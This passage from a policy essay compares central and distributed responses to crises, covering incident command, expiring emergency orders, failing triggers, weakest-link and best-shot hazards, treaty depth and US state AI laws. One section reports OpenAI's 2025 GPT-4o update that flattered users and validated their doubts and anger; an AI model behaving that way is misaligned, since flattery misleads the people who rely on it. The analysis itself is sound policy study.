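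Boin, Busuioc and Groenleer concluded that Europe's networks were a logical product of the EU building its crisis capacity piecemeal. They thought the networks' shortcomings might make some elements of a lead agency necessary, which could produce a hybrid. Their comparison rests on reasoning and does not measure response times, so it supports the intermediate position as plausible more than as proven. An earlier policy brief, *Preparing for transboundary threats* (Boin, Ekengren and colleagues, 2009), argued that the EU should play a pivotal role in improving Europe's capacity to deal with transboundary crises, and discussed how the next European Commission could lead the EU towards a clear role in coordinating their management.

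### One plan for agencies that stay separate

The Incident Command System is a well-known hybrid. State, local and federal fire services in the United States developed it after wildfires in southern California killed 16 people in 13 days in the autumn of 1970. The many agencies that fought those fires used different terms, radio frequencies and chains of command. Emergency services across the country now use the system for other disasters as well.

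The system assigns authority for one incident at a time. An incident commander sets the objectives, and the heads of operations, planning, logistics and finance report to the commander. Everybody has one supervisor, and each supervisor normally directs three to seven people. An agency that lends a crew lets the commander assign the crew's tasks, but still employs the crew and keeps its own legal powers. If the incident grows, the commander can hand over to somebody more senior in a formal briefing. The command structure dissolves when the work ends.

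When several agencies have legal responsibility for the same incident, they form a unified command. Each names a commander, the commanders jointly approve one set of objectives and one plan, and a single operations chief directs all the crews. The agencies still decide jointly, but through a handful of people in one place. If the commanders cannot agree, American agencies usually defer to the one with primary responsibility for the disputed matter.

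The police chiefs of the three towns troubled by burglars could agree to a similar arrangement. If the gang struck two towns in a week, the chief of the town hit first would direct ten officers from each department for 14 days and then report to all three councils. Each town would keep its own police and its own policy on everything else.

Incident command works well partly because fire services share a goal and train together. Competing AI companies and rival governments do neither, and an AI incident may have no single location where their representatives can meet. Proponents can fairly borrow the principle that a centre may lend authority for a limited task without giving it up, but they cannot assume that it would work as smoothly outside the fire services.

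### Why an expiry date permits earlier action

An expiry date reduces the harm done by a false alarm, so an official should act at a lower probability of a real hazard. The threshold probability is the harm done by acting divided by the harm averted. Suppose that shutting down a service does 0.1 units of harm a day, and that a real hazard requires a 60-day shutdown, which averts 20 units of harm. An order that lasts 60 days even if the alarm is false does 6 units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of a real hazard is above 30 per cent.

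Now let the order expire after ten days, by which time the official knows whether the hazard is real and renews the order only if it is. A false alarm then costs 1 instead of 6. A true alarm still costs 6 and averts 20, a net gain of 14. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, acting is worthwhile when

14p > 1 − p

which holds above about 7 per cent. If the evidence starts at 1 per cent and doubles the odds every two days, as in the earlier example, an official with the ten-day order acts between days 5 and 6. An official with only the 60-day order waits until nearly day 11. Harm that doubles every two days grows 6-fold in between.

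The gain depends on how quickly the truth emerges and on whether short measures are really cheap.

| Assumptions | Threshold for a fixed 60-day order | Threshold for a renewable 10-day order |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 30% | 7% |
| The official needs 30 days to learn the truth | 30% | 18% |
| Every shutdown also costs 2, however short | 40% | 20% |

In the second row, the official has to renew a mistaken order twice before discovering the mistake. The third row fits a hospital or a bank, where even a brief interruption may do patients or customers lasting harm. An expiry date helps in every case shown, but most when an investigation can start at once and finish before the order lapses.

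Expiry also changes the reversion rule, so that a centre with a veto can no longer prolong a measure but can end one by refusing to renew it, even while the hazard is still growing. In 2004 the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a compromise, under which a legislature could first extend emergency powers by a simple majority, but would need 60, then 70 and finally 80 per cent for later extensions. These rising thresholds would make the powers steadily harder to prolong in a doubtful emergency, while still allowing them to continue in a real and widely recognised one.

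Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if both Houses of Parliament do not approve them within seven days of their being laid before Parliament. The government can make new regulations, so the time limit forces a new decision without guaranteeing that it is made carefully. Renewal can easily become routine, as it has with the long-running American emergency over Iran.

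### Chatham House's proposals for AI

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and private control of the technology make binding global coordination nearly impossible at present. They think a crisis might briefly make it possible, so governments and companies should prepare what they would need in advance.

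Their first proposal is for ready-made agreements: draft treaties in which states settle the scope, main obligations and general approach to compliance before any crisis. States would write these treaties in modules, combine the ones that fitted the event, and rely where possible on existing bodies for enforcement. Separating drafting from formal approval would let governments show support early and postpone the hardest disputes, such as those over sovereignty and sharing costs.

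Wilkinson and colleagues cite as their precedent the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, for which an American-led draft existed years before governments agreed to it in 2016. The draft saved time once the political will existed but did not create that will, and the amendment still took effect only in January 2019. Kigali is therefore better evidence that preparation shortens negotiations than that it can produce an agreement in an emergency.

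Chatham House also wants governments to agree on red lines, meaning levels or types of AI risk they consider unacceptable. Crossing one would trigger a specific protocol, such as reporting a threat when AI contributes to the design of a biological weapon. Companies could use the same red lines to coordinate shutting down or repairing their models.

Each country would give its AI safety institute a formal role in crisis response and the money to carry it out. Most institutes now only test, research and advise. Governments would also create emergency powers that take effect automatically when defined triggers are met, including powers to demand data quickly and temporarily restrict operations. These powers would be subject to the courts, public scrutiny and strict transparency. Teams of experts from allied countries' institutes would help diagnose and contain incidents.

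These proposals would save different amounts of time. A draft treaty spares governments from writing a text during the crisis, but they still have to consent to it then. A national power with a defined trigger needs no further consent, so it can remove most of the decision time. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that using a ready-made agreement would still depend on political will at the time, and they call their whole approach "explicitly second-best" to agreeing on rules before a crisis.

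### How triggers fail

A trigger can miss a hazard that its designers did not foresee. In 2017 the World Bank issued bonds that were meant to release money to poor countries during epidemics. They paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020, because the terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country. They paid out for Covid-19 only in April 2020, partly because the outbreak had to last 12 weeks first. Both conditions protected investors from paying for minor outbreaks.

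Proponents reply that an emergency power can have several triggers. If two independent triggers each catch 70 per cent of real hazards and fire wrongly in two weeks of the year, acting when either fires catches 91 per cent of hazards, with about four false alarms a year, while acting only when both fire catches 49 per cent, with a false alarm about once in 13 years. If each false alarm does 1 unit of harm because the measure expires early, acting when either fires does about 4 units of harm a year through false alarms, compared with nearly 24 if each does 6. Short measures therefore make broad triggers acceptable. A named official could have a residual power to act for a few days on hazards that fit no trigger, but might again hesitate for fear of a false alarm.

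People can also manipulate triggers. A company that has to report any failure affecting 1,000 customers may record one large failure as several small ones, and a leader who wants emergency powers has a reason to exaggerate a threat. The usual remedy is to separate those who declare an emergency from those who gain or lose by it. In the Roman Republic, a consul named the dictator, who normally held office for no more than six months. For AI, protecting employees who report incidents and monitoring systems from outside would make concealment harder. But Wilkinson and colleagues warn that most AI systems run on private infrastructure that authorities cannot see into. Monitoring what systems do in public would reveal only part of their activity, and agreeing on a trigger in advance does not speed up the response if nobody can tell when it has been met.

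Officials may also ignore a trigger. EU governments agreed to limit their budget deficits to 3 per cent of national income, with a procedure that could end in fines. In November 2003, after France and Germany had exceeded the limit, finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. Governments responded in 2011 by changing the voting rule for euro countries, so that a proposed fine takes effect unless a qualified majority rejects it. But in 2016, after Spain and Portugal had failed to correct their deficits, the Commission proposed cancelling their fines and the governments agreed. The new rule did not help because the Commission, which had to propose the fines, was unwilling to punish either country.

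A better reply is to make the first measure automatic, mild and brief, and to require officials to explain publicly why they stopped it if they do. Letting several centres use the power independently also guards against one official's reluctance to act. Mild automatic measures may not contain a severe hazard, but they can slow it while officials investigate.

### Agreeing on the triggers

The centres must first negotiate the emergency powers, and a reluctant centre can veto them. Critics can therefore say that agreeing the powers in advance only moves the problem of unanimity to an earlier date.

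Proponents answer that the earlier date matters a good deal, because a year of bargaining before a hazard exists gives it no time to double. A temporary rule is also easier to accept than a permanent one. In the earlier example, a permanent rule of 8 would leave Centre 2 worse off by 4 than no rule. If the same rule applied only in emergencies, and these took up one-twentieth of the time, Centre 2's average loss would be 0.2. It would sign if it expected the emergency rule to protect it from more than 0.2 of harm. A centre that cannot tell whether it will be the source or the victim of the next emergency also has some reason to choose terms that are fair to both.

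This last argument is weakest for the United States and China, which matter most because they develop most of the leading AI models. Each can therefore be fairly sure that emergency restrictions would fall on its own companies. Wilkinson and colleagues think that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models. Proponents can begin with national powers, which need no foreign consent, and with allied institutes that already trust one another. This group can act quickly on models within its members' reach, but it cannot order the shutdown of models that run elsewhere.

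## Whether a hazard needs every centre to act or only one

A few willing centres with emergency powers can deal with a hazard that any one of them could stop, but not with one that survives if even a single centre does nothing. Critics and defenders of polycentric governance disagree partly about which hazards matter. Critics often have contagious hazards in mind, such as a disease that returns from any country that fails to control it, while defenders often think of rescues and inventions, where one capable centre can help everybody.

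### Minimum, sum and maximum

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount available is the smallest contribution. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest, as when many people pursue a single prize and one success is enough.

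The table shows how much total protection differs between the rules for the five centres that prefer testing standards of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

| Standards in force | Weakest-link (minimum) | Additive (sum) | Best-shot (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each centre acts alone: 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Uniform rule of 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Common minimum of 4 | 4 | 32 | 10 |

The same weak uniform rule doubles protection against a weakest-link hazard but cuts it by more than half against a best-shot hazard. The value of a smaller agreement also depends on the type of hazard. If four centres agree on 8 and leave out Centre 2, the most reluctant, which keeps its own standard of 2, protection against a weakest-link hazard remains at 2.

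Hirshleifer also found that the rule affects how much people contribute. They contribute too little to ordinary public goods because they can rely on others. This problem is milder under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can make up for a person who does nothing. It is worse under the best-shot rule, where one person's effort makes everyone else's unnecessary. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Their experiments, in which people contributed in turn, strongly confirmed the predictions.

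Incentives therefore partly offset the effect of how many centres must act. Although a best-shot hazard needs only one centre to act, a willing centre is harder to find. With a weakest-link hazard, each centre has a good reason to act if it expects the others to, which makes it easier to get the action needed from all of them.

Many hazards fall between these types. The 2001 article *Transnational Public Goods* examines "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution counts most, and "better-shot" goods, where the largest counts most. In both cases, the other contributions still help.

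### Smallpox, vaccines and greenhouse gases

The economist Scott Barrett applied the three rules to global problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). His clearest weakest-link example is disease eradication, which fails if the disease survives in one country. The discovery of the polio vaccines was a best-shot good, because research in the United States produced vaccines the whole world could use. Cutting greenhouse gases is additive, because a tonne of emissions has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from.

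Institutions need to do something different for each type of good. A country will supply a best-shot good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the example of deflecting an asteroid that would otherwise destroy humanity, which a single country would find worthwhile even if nobody else paid. But the country that could act may have little to gain. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only a tenth of research funds went to the diseases of the world's poorest people, who bore nine-tenths of the burden. An additive good such as a stable climate usually needs an enforceable agreement, because each country would rather let others make the cuts.

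For a weakest-link good, the main obstacle can be a country's inability to act. Once every other country has eliminated smallpox, the last has a strong reason to do so too, because everyone can then stop vaccinating. Barrett puts the benefit of eradication at about $1.35 billion a year, compared with about $100 million of international assistance over the whole programme. Eradication still nearly failed, because some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease and voluntary contributions from abroad were small. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government that could help. Resources expresses doubt that eradication would succeed today.

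Critics are right that weakest-link hazards require every centre to act. A central authority could order a country that lacks nurses or vaccine to act, but the order would not supply them. Money and technical help may therefore achieve more than the power to give orders.

### The first and the last of ten centres

Suppose ten centres respond to a hazard independently, each after an average of 5 days. Their delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that a centre that has not yet acted is equally likely to act in any coming hour, however long it has already taken. With ten centres still to act, the first does so after an average of 5/10 of a day. Nine then remain, and the next acts after another 5/9 of a day. The last therefore acts after an average of

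5 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 14.6 days

Suppose the harm doubles every week. A best-shot hazard stops growing when the first centre acts, and a weakest-link hazard stops growing when the last one acts. For an additive hazard, assume each centre starts with a tenth of the harm and stops its share from growing when it acts. The table compares these cases with a central order that always takes effect everywhere on day 6.

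| Who has to act | Average delay | Growth over the average delay | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first of ten (best-shot) | 0.5 days | 1.05-fold | 1.05-fold |
| Each for its own tenth (additive) | 5 days | 1.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| The last of ten (weakest-link) | 14.6 days | 4.3-fold | 5.6-fold |
| Central order | 6 days | 1.8-fold | 1.8-fold |

Both sides can therefore be right, depending on whether a hazard needs every centre to act or only one. A central order would have to take effect within half a day to match the first of ten centres, but would have two weeks to match the last. All ten centres would have acted independently by day 6 in only about 3 cases out of 100.

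The two columns on growth differ because a delay a week longer than average adds more harm than a delay a week shorter prevents. For the additive hazard, this difference reverses the ranking. Independent centres do slightly better than the central order on growth over the average delay, but slightly worse on average growth. The result for average growth depends on the central order never being late. If its delay also followed an exponential distribution, with an average of 6 days, the hazard would grow 2.5-fold on average under the central order, and independent centres would again do better.

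Averages are unreliable for very fast hazards. If harm doubles in less than about 3.5 days, average growth in this model is infinite for both the additive and the weakest-link hazard, because a few extremely long delays dominate the average. Real harm cannot grow without limit, but a planner should still worry more about the slowest centre than about the typical one.

The results also depend on the delays being independent. Suppose every centre has to wait 3 days for the same laboratory result and then takes another 2 days on average, again exponentially distributed. Each centre still takes 5 days on average, but the first acts after 3.2 days and the last after 8.9. The harm grows about 1.4-fold in 3.2 days and 2.4-fold in 8.9 days. Shared delays therefore make having many centres less of an advantage against a best-shot hazard and less of a disadvantage against a weakest-link hazard.

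The table also favours centralisation by assuming that the central order takes effect in all ten centres at once. If the order only reached them on day 6 and each centre then took as long as before to carry it out, the last would finish after more than 20 days.

### The risk that one centre acts wrongly

If any centre can act for everyone, any centre can also make a mistake for everyone. Suppose a worrying report is false and each of ten centres independently has a 5 per cent chance of acting on it. The chance that at least one does is

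1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A single authority with the same judgement would act wrongly only 5 per cent of the time.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several people each want to act only if acting would serve the common good, and each estimates the benefit with some error but no bias. Any of them can act alone, so the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and it is more likely to be too high when there are more people. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value of acting is −1, one person acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

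One remedy is for each centre to demand stronger evidence when others could also act. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally likely, the only person able to act should do so whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is at least 1. This remedy works without communication, but each person has to know roughly how many others face the same choice.

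Another remedy is a vote. Suppose the ten centres agree that none will act until a certain number have voted to, and each votes for action at the moment it would otherwise have acted.

| Votes needed | Average delay if the hazard is real | Chance of acting on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 days | 40% |
| 2 | 1.1 days | 9% |
| 3 | 1.7 days | 1% |
| 6 | 4.2 days | 0.0003% |

Requiring a second centre to vote for action removes most of the false alarms and delays the response by about half a day, which adds little harm if harm doubles weekly. Requiring a full majority delays the response by nearly four days and prevents few further mistakes. However, the benefit of voting depends on the centres making separate errors, because a vote will not prevent a mistaken response if the same misleading report convinces all ten.

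The curse works in reverse when a response needs every centre to act, a problem Bostrom and his co-authors call "spoiling". If each of ten centres independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly dismissing a real weakest-link hazard, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one leaves it uncontrolled. One centre's dismissal hardly matters against a best-shot hazard, because the response fails only if all ten make the same mistake.

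One objection is that many people who acted against the views of their peers turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse can be useful where something else already discourages people from acting alone. This is often the case in emergencies, because centres wait for one another and officials fear false alarms. The curse is most worrying for actions that are hard to reverse and that place little burden on the centre taking them but a heavy one on others.

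### Three AI hazards

AI hazards also differ in how many centres have to act. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a primer that lists this as one of the factors that may determine how difficult collective action on AI will be.

A faulty model that only its developer hosts is a best-shot hazard, because the developer can stop it for everybody. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on a Thursday and the problem was clear by Sunday. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. The whole response took about five days, and more than half of that time was spent detecting the problem.

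However, this case lacks the usual speed advantage of a best-shot hazard. Other centres could warn OpenAI, but only OpenAI could restore the old version, so the response was only as fast as that one company's. A government with power over the host is a second centre that can stop the model, but it also adds a second chance of error. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic called the export-control order that led it to suspend the two models in June 2026 a "misunderstanding". If Anthropic was right, one centre's false alarm affected users worldwide.

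Model weights that people have already copied to many countries are a weakest-link hazard if a single misuse could do enormous harm. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. OpenAI could not have reversed that release, and users were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month. A host can monitor users, block them, update the safeguards or discontinue the model, but it loses all these powers over a downloaded copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out.

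Removing the weights from popular websites still helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though determined ones can find copies elsewhere. A hazard that grows with the number of users, such as routine fraud, is therefore closer to additive, and each website that removes the model reduces it. The remaining copies matter more for a weapon that one group could build. A central authority has little advantage in that case unless it can find those copies, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers cannot centrally monitor how people use downloaded models.

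Fixing a software flaw that affects many operators involves two tasks. Writing the patch is a best-shot task, because one correct patch can serve every operator. Installing it is mostly additive, since each operator that does so protects its own systems. Installation becomes more like a weakest-link task when operators share networks or suppliers, because an attacker who enters through one unpatched system can reach the others.

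Organisations are slow to install patches. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that the median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 days to 43, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports. If attacks doubled every week, they would grow about 70-fold in 43 days. The organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The report quoted by CyberScoop attributes this to too many flaws and too little time to patch them. An order to patch faster would help operators choose which flaw to fix first, but it would not give them more staff. Where a supplier runs the software for its customers, it can install the patch for all of them, which makes the whole task best-shot.

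### How a hazard changes class

A hazard can change class while centres are deciding what to do. Suppose one company holds a dangerous model, somebody leaks the weights, and the number of holders doubles every two days. All the holders are willing to delete their copies, with exponential delays as before, averaging 5 days. The table shows how long deletion would take if copying stopped on a given day.

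| Day on which copying stops | Holders | Average time until the last copy is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 days |
| 4 | 4 | 10 days |
| 8 | 16 | 17 days |
| 20 | 1,024 | 38 days |

On day 0, the hazard is a best-shot problem, because one company can end it. A few days later it is a weakest-link problem, because every holder must delete its copy. Every two days of further copying eventually add about three and a half days to the deletion. It also soon becomes unrealistic to assume that all holders are willing to delete. If each has an independent 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all comply is 44 per cent with 16 holders and practically zero with 1,024.

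Even before a leak, the hazard is best-shot only while one company has such a model. If ten developers each have one, all ten must refrain from publishing, and the unilateralist's curse applies. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar failure of secrecy. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

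A hazard can also become easier to stop. If a leaked model helps people exploit a flaw in one widely used program, no centre can recall every copy of the model, but the program's supplier can repair the flaw. Part of the response is then best-shot again, although operators still have to install the repair.

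## How weak shared rules have been in treaties, regulation and AI

A common rule can look strict but change nothing because every participant already meets it. To test whether having many centres produces weak policy, we need to know what each centre would have done without the rule. Political scientists have tried to estimate this for treaties. Most laws on advanced AI are less than two years old, so the best evidence on AI comes from comparing what centres have adopted alone with what they have adopted together.

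### Treaties that ask for little

In the early 1990s several scholars reported that states comply with most treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but argued that states choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance may only mean that they avoid demanding ones. They imagined a school board member who cuts rehearsals, hears few mistakes at the next concerts and concludes that orchestras don't need to rehearse, when the orchestras may have chosen easier pieces.

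Downs and his co-authors define the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and could agree to cut them. Say that a country that cheats gains G once, and then loses the benefit of the treaty, B, in each of the n periods for which the other country punishes it. If each period counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before, cheating does not pay as long as

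G ≤ B × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

Two periods of punishment outweigh a temptation of up to 1.85 times B, and permanent punishment outweighs one of up to 19 times B. Deeper cuts increase the temptation faster than they increase the benefit, B. In the model, sustaining a 5 per cent cut takes two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

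The model has only two countries, with identical interests. Their treaty is shallow because neither can punish cheating severely enough, whereas in Underdal's explanation a reluctant party holds the others back. Better enforcement would deepen such a treaty, but majority voting would not.

Downs and colleagues looked for treaties that had no enforcement but required countries to act very differently from how they would have acted anyway, and found few. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles froze land-based launchers at their existing number and let both sides add missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the early reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. Governments reached consensus on a plan for the Mediterranean by removing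 any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased.

The START treaty may be an exception. It cut nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent, but the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, and nobody can say how many warheads it would have kept without the treaty.

Some rules became stricter as enforcement improved. Between 1954 and 1978, states tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. A new convention in 1978 required tankers to have separate ballast tanks instead. An inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks, and a port can detain a ship that lacks the right certificate. Detention cost the operator around $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. In trade, either party to a dispute could once veto a panel's findings. Under the World Trade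 Organization, retaliation goes ahead unless every member opposes it, and Downs and colleagues believe governments would not have agreed to the deeper trade commitments of the 1990s without that change.

This is strong evidence that high compliance proves little, but weaker evidence of how shallow treaties generally are. Downs and colleagues chose the cases themselves, and by their own account, their estimates of what states would have done without the treaties are crude. A shallow treaty can also become deeper. The Montreal Protocol looked modest in its first years, but its members have since tightened it repeatedly through the adjustment procedure.

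### Whether demanding treaties lose members

If reluctant states stay out of strict treaties, negotiators have a reason to write weak ones. Downs and colleagues thought this might explain why treaties with many members tend to be shallow, but said they did not know whether the trade-off was real. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested for the trade-off in 211 environmental treaties that any country could join. They recorded whether each treaty had certain features and compared how many countries had ratified each one by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open and what it covered.

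| Feature of the treaty | Associated difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Quantified targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |
| Aid for any member | 79% more |
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more |

Only the first result clearly supports the idea of a trade-off. A treaty with both quantified targets and aid for developing countries would attract about five times as many members as one with neither (0.70 × 7.48 ≈ 5.2). Bernauer and his co-authors conclude that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to gain members.

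The figure of 7.48 for aid can't be purely an effect of aid, though. The model predicts 28 ratifications for the whaling convention, which offers no aid. Multiplying 28 by 7.48 gives 209, more than the number of countries in the world. Governments probably include aid in treaties that they already want every country to join, so the figure reflects that aim as well as the effect of aid.

The result on enforcement could also mean either that countries don't mind enforcement or that they know most enforcement clauses have no practical force. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a clause existed, and they admit that they cannot rule out the second explanation. Their sample also includes only treaties that governments managed to conclude. A reluctant state weakens a treaty mostly during negotiations, before there is a text to ratify, so these figures provide little evidence about Underdal's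 law.

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a later paper on world trade agreements, notes that the few other comparisons of this kind also find little support for a trade-off. One explanation is that the trade-off should appear only when all members must adopt the same level of policy. If each can accept a different level, a reluctant state can join without lowering the level the others adopt.

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each country sets its own emissions target and must report on it, but is not obliged to meet it. In the last hours of the talks in December 2015, American lawyers found that the text said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. That legal duty would probably have needed the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, which the Obama administration could not get. The organisers changed the word to "should", and the United States joined in 2016 without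 a Senate vote.

The decisive veto player, the US Senate, was inside one centre. A world government made up of people with the Senate's views would have met the same resistance. The concession did bring in the United States, the second-largest emitter, but not reliably. The country left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. It was a member for about nine of the treaty's first ten years, but a government that disliked the treaty could leave as easily as the previous one had joined.

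### Regulators who compete

The political scientist David Vogel collected cases in which competition between regulators made rules stricter. His best-known example, in *Trading Up* (1995), is car exhaust. Federal law let California set tighter limits than the national ones and, from 1977, let other states adopt them. Carmakers would not give up the largest state market, so they built cleaner cars. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard close to California's level and left California free to go further. German manufacturers already built cars for California, so they had less to fear from tighter European limits than their French and Italian rivals, and the German government pressed for those limits.

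Vogel's cases show that upward convergence can happen, and suggest expecting it when the strict jurisdiction has a large, rich market and the rule applies to a product that firms want to sell there. They cannot show how often it happens, because he picked them to explain the mechanism. They also involve a central legislator, since Congress gave California its exemption and later extended the resulting standards to the whole country.

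David Konisky (2007) tested the race to the bottom more systematically. He studied how US states enforced three federal laws, on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste, using annual data from 1985 to 2000. He asked whether each state changed its enforcement when the states it competes with for investment changed theirs. In a race to the bottom, a state would relax enforcement when its competitors are laxer but would not tighten it when they are stricter. Konisky found considerable evidence that states respond to one another, but not in this one-sided way.

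His study concerns enforcement under common federal standards, which limited how lax any state could be. It is therefore better evidence about states under a national minimum than about states with no common rule. It also measures what regulators did, not how much firms polluted.

Laws on AI models resemble rules on cars more than rules on factories. A developer that moved its offices from San Francisco to Texas would probably still have to follow California law if it offered its models to Californians. On Vogel's reasoning, the pressure to relax such laws should be fairly mild.

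### What American states have required of AI developers

California's legislature passed the first major American bill on advanced AI, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down completely, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, objecting that it applied to large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

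A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator. It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 computing operations but placed its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. SB 53 dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement and the yearly audits. It also set a maximum penalty of $1 million, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing to train.

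New York similarly ended up with a weaker law than its legislators first passed. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, also barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on such releases, borrowed heavily from SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York's penalty for repeated violations is still higher than California's.

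Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, a safeguard that California had dropped with SB 1047. A federal draft of June 2026 went further. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft's definition of catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage) and its revenue threshold use the same figures as SB 53.

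| Measure | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Outside audits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, means of shutdown, no release at unreasonable risk | Yearly | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | None | $1 million per violation |
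| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Federal draft (June 2026) | Developers of the most powerful models with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety plan, disclose risks before release | Every six months | $1 million per violation per day |

The rules weakened between 2024 and 2025, and some later measures were stricter again. Neither change fits a race to the bottom well. Newsom and Hochul each weakened a bill in their own state. They may have worried about losing AI companies, but New York copied California's law instead of undercutting it, and Illinois added to the usual duties.

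States have moved in different directions, however. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026, after xAI and the US Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May that relies on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The law was clearly weakened, but some of the pressure came from the federal government.

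Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked him to veto it. In Utah, Doug Fiefia withdrew his bill on safety protocols and incident reports, though Keith reports that he plans to bring it back. According to Broadband Breakfast, the trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law. A new proposal usually fails, but a state can act without persuading the other 49.

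### Federal attempts to override the states

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state rules on AI development. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

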